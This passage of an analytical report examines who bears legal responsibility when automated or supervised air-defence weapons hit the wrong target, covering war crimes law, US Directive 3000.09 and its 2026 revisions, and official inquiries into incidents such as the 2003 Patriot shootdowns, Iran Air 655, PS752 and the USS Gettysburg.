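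A supervisor with plenty of time could be guilty of a war crime if he recognized an airliner and let the battery fire, but doubt about the target would rarely be enough. A supervisor who lets his system fire at the slowly turning object, which is probably a missile, has foreseen a risk to civilians, but recklessness normally requires that the risk be unjustifiable. The law of war crimes therefore protects a powerless supervisor fairly well.

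### Commanders and other people's crimes

People often suggest command responsibility as a way around the problem of intent. Under Articles 86 and 87 of the Protocol and Article 28 of the Rome Statute, commanders must prevent and punish war crimes by their subordinates. Article 28 makes a military commander criminally responsible if she knew, or should have known, that forces under her effective control were committing or about to commit such crimes and failed to take reasonable measures. "Should have known" is a much lower standard than the one in Article 30. Bo and colleagues report one scholarly view that a commander could be negligent if she knew of a software update that would make her weapon more accurate and failed to install it.

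Command responsibility requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. A missile battery cannot commit one, because a crime requires a guilty mind, and a commander cannot punish a battery, so the comparison some scholars draw between commanding an autonomous weapon and commanding soldiers fails. If the supervisor had no chance to stop the shot, he committed no crime either, and his commander is not liable under this doctrine, however badly she organized the watch.

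A commander must also have effective control. Some scholars think she has it over an autonomous weapon if she can monitor it constantly, correct its instructions and abort its mission. A closely supervised on-the-loop weapon meets this test, but an out-of-the-loop weapon does not, even though it is the kind for which people most want a commander to answer.

Command responsibility still applies when a human commits the crime. If an activator deliberately sends a weapon to attack a village and her superior knew of the plan and did nothing, he is liable for failing to act, however autonomous the weapon is.

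A commander may also be *directly* liable for deploying the weapon. Bo and colleagues note that the law allows a prosecutor to charge a commander with committing or participating in a war crime, as well as with failing to control subordinates. A direct charge concerns the commander's own conduct, so the prosecutor doesn't have to treat the weapon as a soldier. This approach seems right about whom to charge, and it fits the view that the activator's decision is the one to examine. But the prosecutor must again prove intent. Bo also cites Paola Gaeta, a scholar of international criminal law, who doubts whether an attack caused by the system's failure is the commander's act at all.

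Direct liability therefore reaches a commander who uses a weapon she knows will kill civilians, and perhaps one who consciously accepts that it may, but not one who is merely careless.

### Developers and states

A developer who wrote the battery's software might be charged with aiding a war crime, but only if someone else committed or attempted it. The Rome Statute also requires him to have acted "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, so an engineer who knew of a flaw but hoped it would cause no harm would probably escape liability. Bo and colleagues add two practical obstacles: many people contribute to the software, often before the war begins, and war crimes law covers only conduct connected with an armed conflict. A programmer who updates the target criteria during the fighting is easier to prosecute.

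Oimann describes the usual division of fault between makers and users, in which developers are at fault if a machine performs outside its specifications. This would clear the developers in the airliner case, because the battery applied the headquarters staff's criteria exactly.

A state can be responsible even if no court convicts anyone, and it is also responsible for omissions such as failing to review a new weapon. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that military AI complicates individual responsibility but raises no unique issues for state responsibility. States disagree about accidents. The United States holds that unintended harm to civilians from a malfunction is not in itself a violation, while Switzerland holds that states remain responsible for unlawful acts and harm even when a malfunction caused them. Any duty to pay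 compensation depends partly on which view is correct.

### Why the watch is the easiest place to find an offence

Most air-defence errors are likely to fall outside war crimes law because the crew believed it was shooting at an enemy. Many are also fratricides, mistaken killings of one's own or allied forces. The crime of attacking civilians doesn't cover an allied fighter pilot, so prosecutors would have to charge even a reckless shot at him as something else.

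The ICC is also a court of last resort. Under Article 17 of the Statute, it must decline a case if a state with jurisdiction is genuinely investigating or prosecuting it, or if the case is not grave enough. That leaves national law, which can punish carelessness. Some states criminalize certain war crimes committed negligently, according to Bo and colleagues, and others treat careless use of a weapon as an administrative or disciplinary matter. In the United States, ordinary laws on negligent killing might apply, but lawful combatants are immune from domestic prosecution for violence that complies with the law of armed conflict. That immunity mainly protects soldiers from enemy courts and does not stop an army from disciplining its own crew.

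The American Manual for Courts-Martial, which sets out the rules for military trials, defines simple negligence as a failure by someone with a duty of care to use the care a reasonably careful person would use in the same or similar circumstances. Dereliction of duty is, broadly, a failure to do what one's post or orders require, though each country's military law defines it differently.

These offences apply most easily to a person with an assigned watch, a fixed period of duty at a particular post. The roster shows who was at the console at a given time. Standing orders set out that person's duties, such as reading the notices, following the tracks and reporting any doubt. An investigator can compare those orders with the log and the crew's testimony. A supervisor who was looking at his phone has plainly broken the orders.

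It is harder to find an equally clear breach further up the chain of command. The headquarters staff had to judge how broad the target criteria should be, and a defence lawyer could argue that other careful officers would have chosen the same ones. Several people probably contributed to the decision. Perhaps nobody had orders to set up the missing link to the tower, in which case it would be difficult to show that any particular person was derelict.

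The supervisor's inattention may also be punishable even if it made no difference. Suppose he was reading messages when the airliner appeared, but even an attentive supervisor could not have saved it. A charge of negligent killing should fail because his lapse did not cause the deaths, but a charge of neglecting his watch might succeed. That could be a fair punishment for reading messages on duty, yet newspapers would probably report that the army had punished the man responsible for the deaths. Military law can thus produce a moral crumple zone without convicting anyone wrongly.

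Comparing a supervisor with a reasonably careful person in the same circumstances protects him if he ran out of time, but less well if the system made his lapse likely. Bo cites Jonathan Kwik's term "forced errors" for human mistakes that earlier decisions in the system made inevitable. Inattention in the fifth hour of an uneventful watch may not be quite inevitable, but Hawley's work on Patriot crews suggests that commanders should expect it. Bo and colleagues add that over-trust in machines and confusing screens may keep users from noticing a risk, which can make negligence hard to prove. This point helps a supervisor who misread a track more than one who looked away.

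Bo (2025) expects the law to move further in this direction. As machines do more of the targeting and humans increasingly supervise them, failures of supervision will become the main human conduct that leads to civilian deaths, and prosecutors will turn to crimes of omission. She asks whether courts will then wrongly hold operators responsible, as happened after some aircraft and self-driving car accidents.

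The table gives the main form of liability for each role and the obstacles to establishing it. "Commander" means the superior of the approver, supervisor or activator.

| Role | In-the-loop | On-the-loop | Out-of-the-loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver | War crime, negligence or dereliction. *Obstacle:* she honestly believed the machine's label | No such role | No such role |
| Supervisor | No such role | War crime by omission. *Obstacle:* he must have been able to stop the shot. Dereliction is easier to prove | No such role |
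| Activator | No automatic mode to answer for | War crime or negligence in activating. *Obstacle:* she seldom knew that civilians would be hit | The same. *Obstacle:* also, doubt that the weapon's failure is her act |
| Commander | Command responsibility. *Obstacle:* the approver must have committed a crime | Command responsibility, or direct liability for deployment. *Obstacle:* no subordinate's crime, or no intent | Direct liability for deployment. *Obstacle:* proof of intent |
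| Developer | Aiding a war crime. *Obstacle:* he must have meant to help it | The same. *Obstacle:* also, tracing one person's part in the software | The same as on-the-loop |
| State | Responsibility for its agents' violations. *Obstacle:* a reasonable mistake may violate nothing | The same. *Obstacle:* also, dispute over malfunctions | The same as on-the-loop |

An army could extend liability for dereliction further up the chain of command by giving whoever switches on the automatic mode duties as specific as the supervisor's, such as confirming that the line to the tower works. An activator who skipped these duties would then be as easy to charge as a supervisor who looked at his phone.

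## How the US directive on weapon autonomy assigns responsibility

A charge of dereliction requires a specific duty that the accused neglected. For the Americans who build, approve and operate automatic weapons, many of those duties come from Directive 3000.09, an internal order of the US Department of Defense. *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) replaced the first version, from November 2012. It assigns tasks to offices and people but sets no penalties. It can be used to identify who had a duty before a wrong engagement, but others decide on blame and punishment.

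### Three categories and an undefined phrase

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. Once activated, an *autonomous weapon system* can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An *operator-supervised autonomous weapon system* can do the same, but its design lets operators step in and end an engagement. A *semi-autonomous weapon system* is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

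These categories roughly correspond to out-of-the-loop, on-the-loop and in-the-loop. A semi-autonomous weapon may find possible targets, suggest them to the operator, time the shot and steer itself to impact, provided the operator chose the target. A weapon's category also depends on how the military intends to use it. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly complete a mission alone but waits for its operator's decision, so it can count as semi-autonomous until a unit changes its procedures.

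The definition of a supervised weapon requires that operators be able to intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which limits the damage but doesn't guarantee that they can stop any particular shot. Suppose the supervisor at the airfield could save a second friendly fighter but never the first. The battery would fit the definition only if losing one fighter were acceptable. If it isn't, nobody should have labelled the battery operator-supervised, and that label helps to determine which officials must approve the weapon.

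The directive requires every weapon it covers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". It doesn't define "appropriate". According to a 2016 American statement cited by Just Security, the vagueness is deliberate because the right level of judgment changes with the weapon's surroundings. The phrase refers to the use of force in general rather than to each engagement, and it covers commanders as well as operators. The captain who set her ship's position, hours and target criteria at noon had arguably exercised all the judgment the directive requires, even if nobody looked at the track the system later fired on.

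The directive therefore contains no general rule that a human must be in the loop, although officials have implied that it does. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official who claimed in June 2026 that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". The official added that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for the lawful use of any AI tool. The directive is consistent with the second statement, but it also gives duties to people who are neither operators nor their commanders.

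### Who must do what

The table lists the main duties.

| Who | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Heads of the military departments (such as the Army and Navy), of Special Operations Command and of the defence agencies | Design weapons for appropriate human judgment; test them; write procedures; certify that operators have trained; obtain legal reviews; submit weapons for senior review |
| Under secretary for research and engineering | Oversee standards for development tests, safety certification and reliability |
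| Director of operational test and evaluation | Oversee standards for realistic tests, and judge whether the weapons this office oversees have met them |
| Combatant commanders, who lead American forces in a region or for a type of mission | Use weapons only as their design, testing and approval allow |
| Anyone who authorizes, directs or operates a weapon | Take appropriate care; obey the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement |

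On the warship in the earlier example, the captain authorizes the automatic mode, the officer of the watch directs its use, and the supervisor operates it. The directive requires all three to use appropriate care. It doesn't rank their responsibility or specify how much care is appropriate, so an inquiry would have to work out what each could control.

The directive requires designers to give the supervisor a console that clearly shows which actions the operator must take and which the weapon will take by itself, reports the system's status, and gives clear steps for switching functions on and off. It sets no minimum time for a supervisor to act, but it lists human error and faulty interaction between human and machine among the causes of a weapon's "failure", along with malfunctions, jamming and coding mistakes. It also requires the services to design weapons so that failures are unlikely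 and do limited harm. Under this definition of failure, designers should plan for a supervisor's lapse five hours into an uneventful watch. They don't have to eliminate the risk, because the directive only requires them to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives.

The duty to certify training can work against the supervisor. Suppose the Army certified that he understood the battery's limits, including its weakness with steeply descending fighters. If the battery then destroyed such a fighter, a prosecutor could use the certificate to show that the supervisor knew what to look for, though it wouldn't show whether he had time to look.

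### Six approvals from four offices

Some autonomous weapons also need senior review. Before formal development begins, such a weapon needs approval from the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-ranking American military officer. It needs approval again before fielding, which means any operational use, even of a prototype. At that stage the approvers are the policy under secretary, the vice chairman, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

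At the development stage, the officials mostly judge a plan. They verify that the design will allow appropriate human judgment, that the weapon will complete engagements within the time and area its commanders intend, that the design accounts for risks to people and things that aren't targets, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. Before fielding, they require tests of the weapon under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it, and a demonstration that engineers can reprogram it quickly when it doesn't work as intended. They also verify that trained operators find the controls easy to understand and that monitoring is in place to catch changes in how and where the weapon operates.

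If a reviewed weapon killed the wrong people because its supervisors never had a workable role, an inquiry could ask four senior offices what evidence they had relied on. The review is the directive's best protection against a moral crumple zone, because it records in advance that senior officials judged the human's role to be adequate. Their approval covers the weapon in general, so it wouldn't excuse a captain who used it beside an air route the officials didn't know about.

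A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures have changed so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. A working group of officials from the relevant offices advises on whether a weapon needs review, but only when a service or agency asks.

The directive exempts four groups of weapons from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the military intends them to work autonomously;
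- operator-supervised weapons that engage materiel (equipment, as opposed to people) in local defence against urgent or saturation attacks on a staffed installation, or on a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people aboard;
- operator-supervised weapons that engage materiel to defend deployed vehicles or vessels that are remotely piloted or autonomous;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, which would presumably include jamming a drone's radio.

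The deputy secretary of defense can waive senior review in cases of "urgent military need" if one of the four offices asks. The duties of testing, training and care still apply, and one senior official is on record as having decided to skip the review. The directive sets no time limit on the waiver.

The directive does not cover some weapons, including cyber capabilities, unguided munitions and mines. A modern version of the Captor, a mine that released a torpedo when it detected the right sound, might therefore need none of these approvals, even though it would select its target without any human nearby.

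Just Security argues that the directive most naturally means the United States doesn't currently authorize any offensive fully autonomous weapon. That goes further than the text, which doesn't ban such weapons but requires them to have the approvals or a waiver. Just Security also notes that the Pentagon has never directly stated that it is not deploying one.

### Who answers for the defensive weapons

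The exemption for local defence fits most of the on-the-loop weapons in this debate. A Patriot battery guarding an airfield, a C-RAM gun at a base and a warship's Phalanx would all seem to qualify, although the directive doesn't name any fielded weapon. Some of them would not need approval anyway because they are older than the directive, which requires approval before formal development and before fielding. The Army fielded Patriot in 1984, 28 years before the directive's first version.

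A weapon exempt from sign-off by top officials outside the service must still go through the ordinary approvals for buying weapons, legal review and realistic testing, and its designers must still give the supervisor an understandable console. Most of these duties belong to the head of a military department, so responsibility extends beyond testers, commanders and crews to a senior official. The exemption removes the requirement that those outside officials verify that the supervisor can exercise judgment.

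When a weapon's intended use is exempt from senior review, a written determination could partly replace that review. The directive requires the Pentagon's purchasing rules to make someone document, before development and again before fielding, the determination that the use is exempt. For a supervised weapon, that determination includes a claim that operators can intervene before unacceptable damage occurs. The claim would be hard to defend at an inquiry if the document's author knew that a typical supervisor would have two seconds. But the directive doesn't require the author to estimate the time, so a vague determination would probably pass.

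Combatant commanders are responsible for keeping exempt weapons within the exemption. If a unit moved its battery forward and used the automatic mode to seek out and attack enemy aircraft over enemy territory, that would no longer be local defence, and the combatant commander would have to obtain senior approval or stop it. The captain's six hours beside the air route fall within the exemption because she is defending a crewed ship against missiles, and the exemption sets no conditions on how long automatic fire lasts or whether airliners pass nearby.

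The exemption also depends on which targets the military intends the weapon to engage. If the battery misidentifies an allied fighter or an airliner as a missile and destroys it, the accident doesn't prove that the weapon should have had senior review, because its intended targets were still missiles.

There is a good case for exempting local defence when a saturation attack threatens a crewed ship. The directive also exempts supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vessels, but the case for this is weaker because nobody aboard is at risk. The case for exemption also depends on familiar defences being well understood, which Hawley's history of Patriot gives reason to doubt.

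### Tanks that scatter

Semi-autonomous weapons need no senior review, so it matters what their operators have to select. An operator can select a "specific target group" instead of a single target. The directive's glossary describes this as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and expressly excludes a general class, such as every tank of a given model.

Just Security tests the definition with the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter for cover before the drones arrive, and it is unclear whether the swarm may then search for them one by one.

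A tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour covers ten kilometres in 20 minutes, so the tanks could be anywhere in a circle of more than 300 square kilometres. If the group means those particular vehicles, the drones would have to recognize them wherever they have gone. Drones that recognize only a type of tank would in practice attack any tank of that type within the circle, and the glossary rules out selecting targets that way. If the group means the formation, it no longer exists, and nobody has selected the tanks the drones find. On both readings, unless an operator picks the new targets, the swarm has become an autonomous weapon partway through its flight, and an offensive weapon of that kind needs senior review.

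As a partial remedy, the directive requires weapons to complete engagements within a time and area consistent with what their commanders and operators intended, or else to end the engagement or get more input from an operator. A swarm that has lost its formation should turn back or request operator input. But this requirement protects people only if the commander has set usable limits, such as allowing the drones to attack only within a kilometre of where reconnaissance located the tanks.

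Suppose she set none, and a drone destroys a civilian bulldozer eight kilometres from that point. Just Security finds it unclear whether, or how, command responsibility could reach the commander who approved the original target. In the strict legal sense it probably couldn't, because that doctrine requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. Her own decision is a better basis for holding her responsible. She approved an attack on a formation and can truthfully deny approving one on the bulldozer, but she also launched weapons that would search on their own, against vehicles that had 20 minutes to move and good reason to scatter. She should answer for that decision as an activator.

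Calling the swarm semi-autonomous directs attention to the wrong act, because it implies that the operator chose whatever the drones hit. The label also shields the people who applied it and so exempted the swarm from senior review. If they knew the drones would keep searching after losing the group, they could hardly claim to have intended attacks only on targets an operator had selected.

### A new directive, due in September

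President Trump ordered an update of the directive in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on 5 June, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. The memorandum gave the secretary of war, as the administration now calls the defence secretary, 90 days to issue the update, making the deadline 3 September. It also requires a review every year.

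The memorandum's paragraph on accountability makes commanders and agency heads accountable for meeting its obligations on censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and privacy. It does not cover who is accountable when a weapon hits the wrong target. The Council on Foreign Relations reads the memorandum more broadly, as placing accountability for military AI in the chain of command instead of with outside regulators.

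The memorandum's requirement that AI systems be "controllable" is more relevant to supervisors. It means that people can monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A battery might meet that definition even if its supervisor could switch it off only after it had destroyed the first fighter. A directive that only matched the memorandum would not have to guarantee the supervisor a usable veto.

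The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system on which American forces depend. The requirement follows a February dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over issues including the use of its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. A developer that cannot stop a particular use is less responsible if that use goes wrong, so the officials who chose it bear more of the responsibility.

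It is uncertain whether the Pentagon has issued the update. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Directives*, still showed the January 2023 text on 13 August, three weeks before the deadline. No news of a new version seems to have appeared by early December, but the Pentagon could have issued one without announcing it, as it did when it changed its targeting doctrine in April.

### Software that starts the action

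Bloomberg reviewed that doctrine, which sets out how American forces choose what to attack, and NDTV published its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future describes a shift from humans who initiate actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and suggests that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. The chapter, which is a forecast and not an order to crews, also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for ethical guidelines, which the doctrine doesn't supply.

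If the forecast proves right, staff officers who now pick targets would instead supervise software that picks them. They would do this long before anyone fired, with the same problems of time and information as people who supervise weapons, and the directive might not apply to their work because it excludes systems that aren't weapons. Software could choose a building and assign it to a bomber whose crew releases the bomb. The crew would count as the humans in the loop even though they relied entirely on the software to identify the building.

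Such errors can happen without an autonomous weapon, or even AI. NOTUS reports that early in the war in Iran, an American strike mistakenly hit a girls' school that was labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. In such a case, the people who maintained the data may bear more responsibility than the crew that fired.

The Pentagon replied to Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that its AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. Both claims could be true if the critical decision is activating an automatic mode and older automatic defences don't count as AI. The Phalanx, one of those older defences, can fire without anyone approving the shot, which few people would guess from the Pentagon's statement.

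Congress could give some of the directive's rules the force of law. According to NOTUS, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, which had not reached the floor in June, would forbid using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The phrase comes from the directive, and neither document defines it. The bill would also turn some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. Those reports might matter more than the phrase. If a battery had nearly fired on two airliners before destroying a third, for example, a record of the near misses would show that its commanders had been warned.

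Horowitz, whom the Pentagon put in charge of updating the directive in 2022, told NOTUS that he is not especially worried about the revision, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He still thinks Congress could make a difference by writing the human's central role in decisions about force into law. Unlike a directive, which a defence secretary can revise, a statute can be changed only by Congress.

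### Fewer people to do the checking

The directive's duties protect a supervisor only if someone carries them out. The directive requires AI in any weapon, exempt or not, to be consistent with the department's plan for responsible AI, and the officials who approve a weapon must verify this before it is fielded. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on 14 October 2026 that much of that plan remained undone. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were incomplete in April, and the office that oversees responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts in February.

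The GAO also surveyed officials on ten AI projects, some of them weapons, and KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarizes the answers. Four said that their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. But under the directive, monitoring is supposed to reveal when a weapon's surroundings have changed enough to require new tests. Without monitoring, a supervisor may be the first person to encounter the change and may have only a few seconds to recognize it.

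The Pentagon is also shortening some of the checks that remain for defensive weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September to speed the approval of weapons against drones. Lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need, services may not repeat a safety review of the same system and use without a material change, and approvers will grant interim permission when tests indicate low or manageable risk. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he issued a corrected copy in November. The memo leaves the rules on using these weapons unchanged, but where such a weapon is an on-the-loop defence exempt from senior review, these are the checks that remain.

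The memo also requires any official who rejects a request to send a signed explanation to a task force. That may discourage refusals, as a similar requirement might for an approver at a console. If an approved weapon later destroys an airliner, an inquiry should ask whether the official who approved it had been free to refuse.

The directive mostly separates the services, which build, test and certify weapons, from the combatant commanders who use them. A planned reorganization could combine some of these roles. Hegseth has proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command with "service-like authorities". *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November aims for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Special Operations Command already has both roles under the directive. If the new command gets them too,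 its commander could be responsible both for certifying that a supervisor's console works and for sending the supervisor to use it. An inquiry would have fewer people to trace, but the certifier would no longer be independent of the user.

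## Whom inquiries blamed after air-defence errors

If supervisors are blamed for engagements they could not stop, the findings of inquiries into real errors should show it. Official inquiries have examined several air-defence errors, some involving weapons that could fire by themselves and others involving weapons that a person had to order to fire. Their findings need careful reading because the inquiries had different purposes. One may list every cause to prevent another accident, while another may be limited to whether somebody was negligent. A crew listed as a cause in the first kind of inquiry may face no penalty.

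### A Tornado taken for a missile

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The aircraft had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes what a Royal Air Force board of inquiry found.

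The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. A symbol on the radar screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The system sent a friend-or-foe query and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage, and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

The crew had about a minute, roughly as long as the supervisor in the airfield illustration had for a slow object, and it might have been enough. The board thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they had practised more on generic threats than on false alarms. They also had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they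 could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider airspace.

The board listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the Patriot and how the Army used it. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered the many types available worldwide, and the board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. The battery had not loaded one of the sets of friend-or-foe codes that all coalition aircraft used. On the British side, the Tornado's friend-or-foe system had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Planners had written the return routes without considering where the Patriot batteries were.

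The summary describes the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning without its own link to headquarters, not that the weapon chose its targets. It doesn't state which mode the battery was in. According to Hawley's history, the Patriots of 2003 were in automatic mode, which would make the crew supervisors. The British wording, in which the crew "launched the missile", sounds more as if they approved the launch. Either way, the crew had a real chance to stop the engagement but little reason to think they should.

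The American investigation reached a narrower conclusion. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's failed transponder. It found no negligence by the Patriot crew, and nobody was charged or disciplined. In Parliament, the junior defence minister Caplin (2004) said no single cause was to blame. The American account therefore blamed the dead airmen's equipment and spared both the Patriot and its crew. The British account criticized the unnamed people who had set the criteria, written the rules and designed the training.

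### Two batteries that agreed

Eleven days later Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, in central Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, as he flew back to his carrier with another jet. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's summary of what happened. One Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told an air-defence command centre, which labelled the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery and the unit it was defending. The reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that they were all seeing the same hostile missile.

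The operators had agreement from another unit's radar, which a supervisor who doubts his own screen would want. But both batteries were Patriots, and if they applied similar rules to the same aircraft, they may have made the same mistake for the same reason. This is only a plausible inference, because the summary doesn't explain why either battery misread the track. Calling someone who knew where the Navy's jets were would have been a better check.

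Accounts differ on how the missiles came to be fired. In the Post's version, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, so someone there approved it. NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a rewritten version of a news report, says the centre ordered the battery to launch status, after which two missiles were launched. It also says soldiers broke the proper procedures for obtaining that status. This version fits Hawley's account of launchers on standby, where an order to get ready was in effect an order to fire. If he is right, someone at the centre may have caused the launch without deciding to fire, a possibility missing from the Post's version.

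There was very little time at any stage. Navy officials told White's father that his son had reported seeing the launches. The missiles destroyed the aircraft in less than ten seconds. Nobody was punished, even for the breach of procedure, and a Central Command spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold "these young men" responsible.

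The press paid at least as much attention to the weapon as to the soldiers, the reverse of what a moral crumple zone would predict. While the Army's findings were still secret, Riggs (2004) asked in *Blue On Blue*, a report for a Texas television station, whether chronic problems with the newly upgraded Patriot had contributed to White's death.

### Guns that hit the wrong thing

Three errors involving anti-aircraft guns are harder to use as evidence about supervisors, partly because the public record of them is thinner.

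In February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi missile flew towards the battleship USS Missouri, which released chaff, a cloud of reflective strips that confuses radar. The Phalanx gun on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in an automatic mode. It locked on to the chaff and fired, and a few rounds struck the Missouri, killing no one. To prevent this, a supervisor on the Jarrett would have had to notice where the gun was pointing, remember that the Missouri lay in the line of fire and stop a momentary burst. The usual accounts blame the gun's reaction to the chaff and mention no punishment.

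In June 1996, during an exercise in the Pacific, the Phalanx gun on the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6 aircraft that was towing a practice target for it. Both crew members ejected and survived. Although the gun aimed itself, the investigators reportedly blamed an officer for ordering it to fire before the aircraft was out of range. In this report's terms he is closest to an activator, and he could have avoided the accident by waiting.

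The third case, the worst and most disputed, happened on 12 October 2007 at the South African army's training ground at Lohatla, where a 35-millimetre anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and wounded more than a dozen. Early press reports described a computer-controlled gun swinging out of control while an officer tried to stop it, while other accounts described a single burst that ended almost at once. The South African authorities later attributed the deaths to a mechanical failure. If they were right, it hardly matters whether the gun needed a human's approval to fire, because a broken part could have fired or turned it either way. Lohatla often appears in lists of autonomous weapons that killed the wrong people, but the official explanation doesn't support including it.

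### Two airliners

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. Captain Will Rogers authorized the shot, so he was an approver. He made the decision a little under four minutes after hearing that the aircraft was a possible threat. Members of his team wrongly told him that it was descending towards the ship and sending a military signal, although the ship's own system held the correct data.

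Navy investigators under Rear Admiral William Fogarty concluded that the equipment had worked and that people had misread it, probably because they were under stress and expected an attack. They did not recommend punishing the captain, Rogers, who kept his command and later received a medal for his service in it. A proposed letter of censure for the officer who coordinated the ship's air defence was never issued. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting liability. Many people outside the Navy blamed Rogers, and his reputation was severely damaged even though his formal record stayed almost clean.

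Iran treated its own crew differently. On 8 January 2020 a unit of the Revolutionary Guards fired two missiles at Ukraine International Flight 752 shortly after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had attacked American bases in Iraq hours earlier and was expecting retaliation. After three days of denials, it admitted shooting down the airliner. According to its aviation authority, the crew had moved the launcher and failed to realign its radar, so the airliner seemed to be approaching from the wrong direction. The operator tried to report the target to his command, but the message did not get through and he fired without permission. A general said the operator had ten seconds to decide.

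In April 2023 an Iranian military court sentenced ten people. The commander of the missile unit reportedly got 13 years, and the other nine got between one and three. An association of victims' families rejected the trial as an attempt to protect more senior officials, who had left the airspace open to civil flights on a night when they expected an attack. A Canadian forensic review found no evidence that the shootdown was planned but held Iran's civil and military authorities responsible for the conditions that led to it. The families' complaint is close to Elish's argument, except that this operator fired the weapon in breach of his instructions rather than failing to stop a machine.

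### The captain of the Gettysburg

Shortly before 2 a.m. on 22 December 2024, in the Red Sea, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18s returning to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman. The first missile destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The second passed one or two plane-lengths behind another jet. The ship had also targeted a third jet but held fire.

The Navy released a redacted version of its investigation in December 2025. Published accounts of it don't state which mode the ship's Aegis system was in, but the investigators treated the shots as the captain's own choice, so on that evidence he belongs with the approvers. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes their judgment that "the decision to shoot was wrong" given all the information he had.

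The crew had poor information. The strike group had launched its first attack on the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, a few hours earlier, and the Houthis had answered with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected. Air Force Times reports that Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. The friend-or-foe system had been failing for weeks, and the people on watch did not know it wasn't working. A helicopter landing on the cruiser reduced the ship's radar coverage until shortly before the shots, and a radar aircraft overhead had equipment trouble. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) adds that the watch was changing at the time. The ship's observers thought every friendly aircraft had already landed.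 The returning jets appeared as "unknown", and the team took them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

TWZ quotes the investigation as counting the condition of the ship's friend-or-foe and data systems among the circumstances of the incident, although The Aviationist states that no mechanical failures contributed. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, and an officer told reporters that the friend-or-foe problem affected other ships too.

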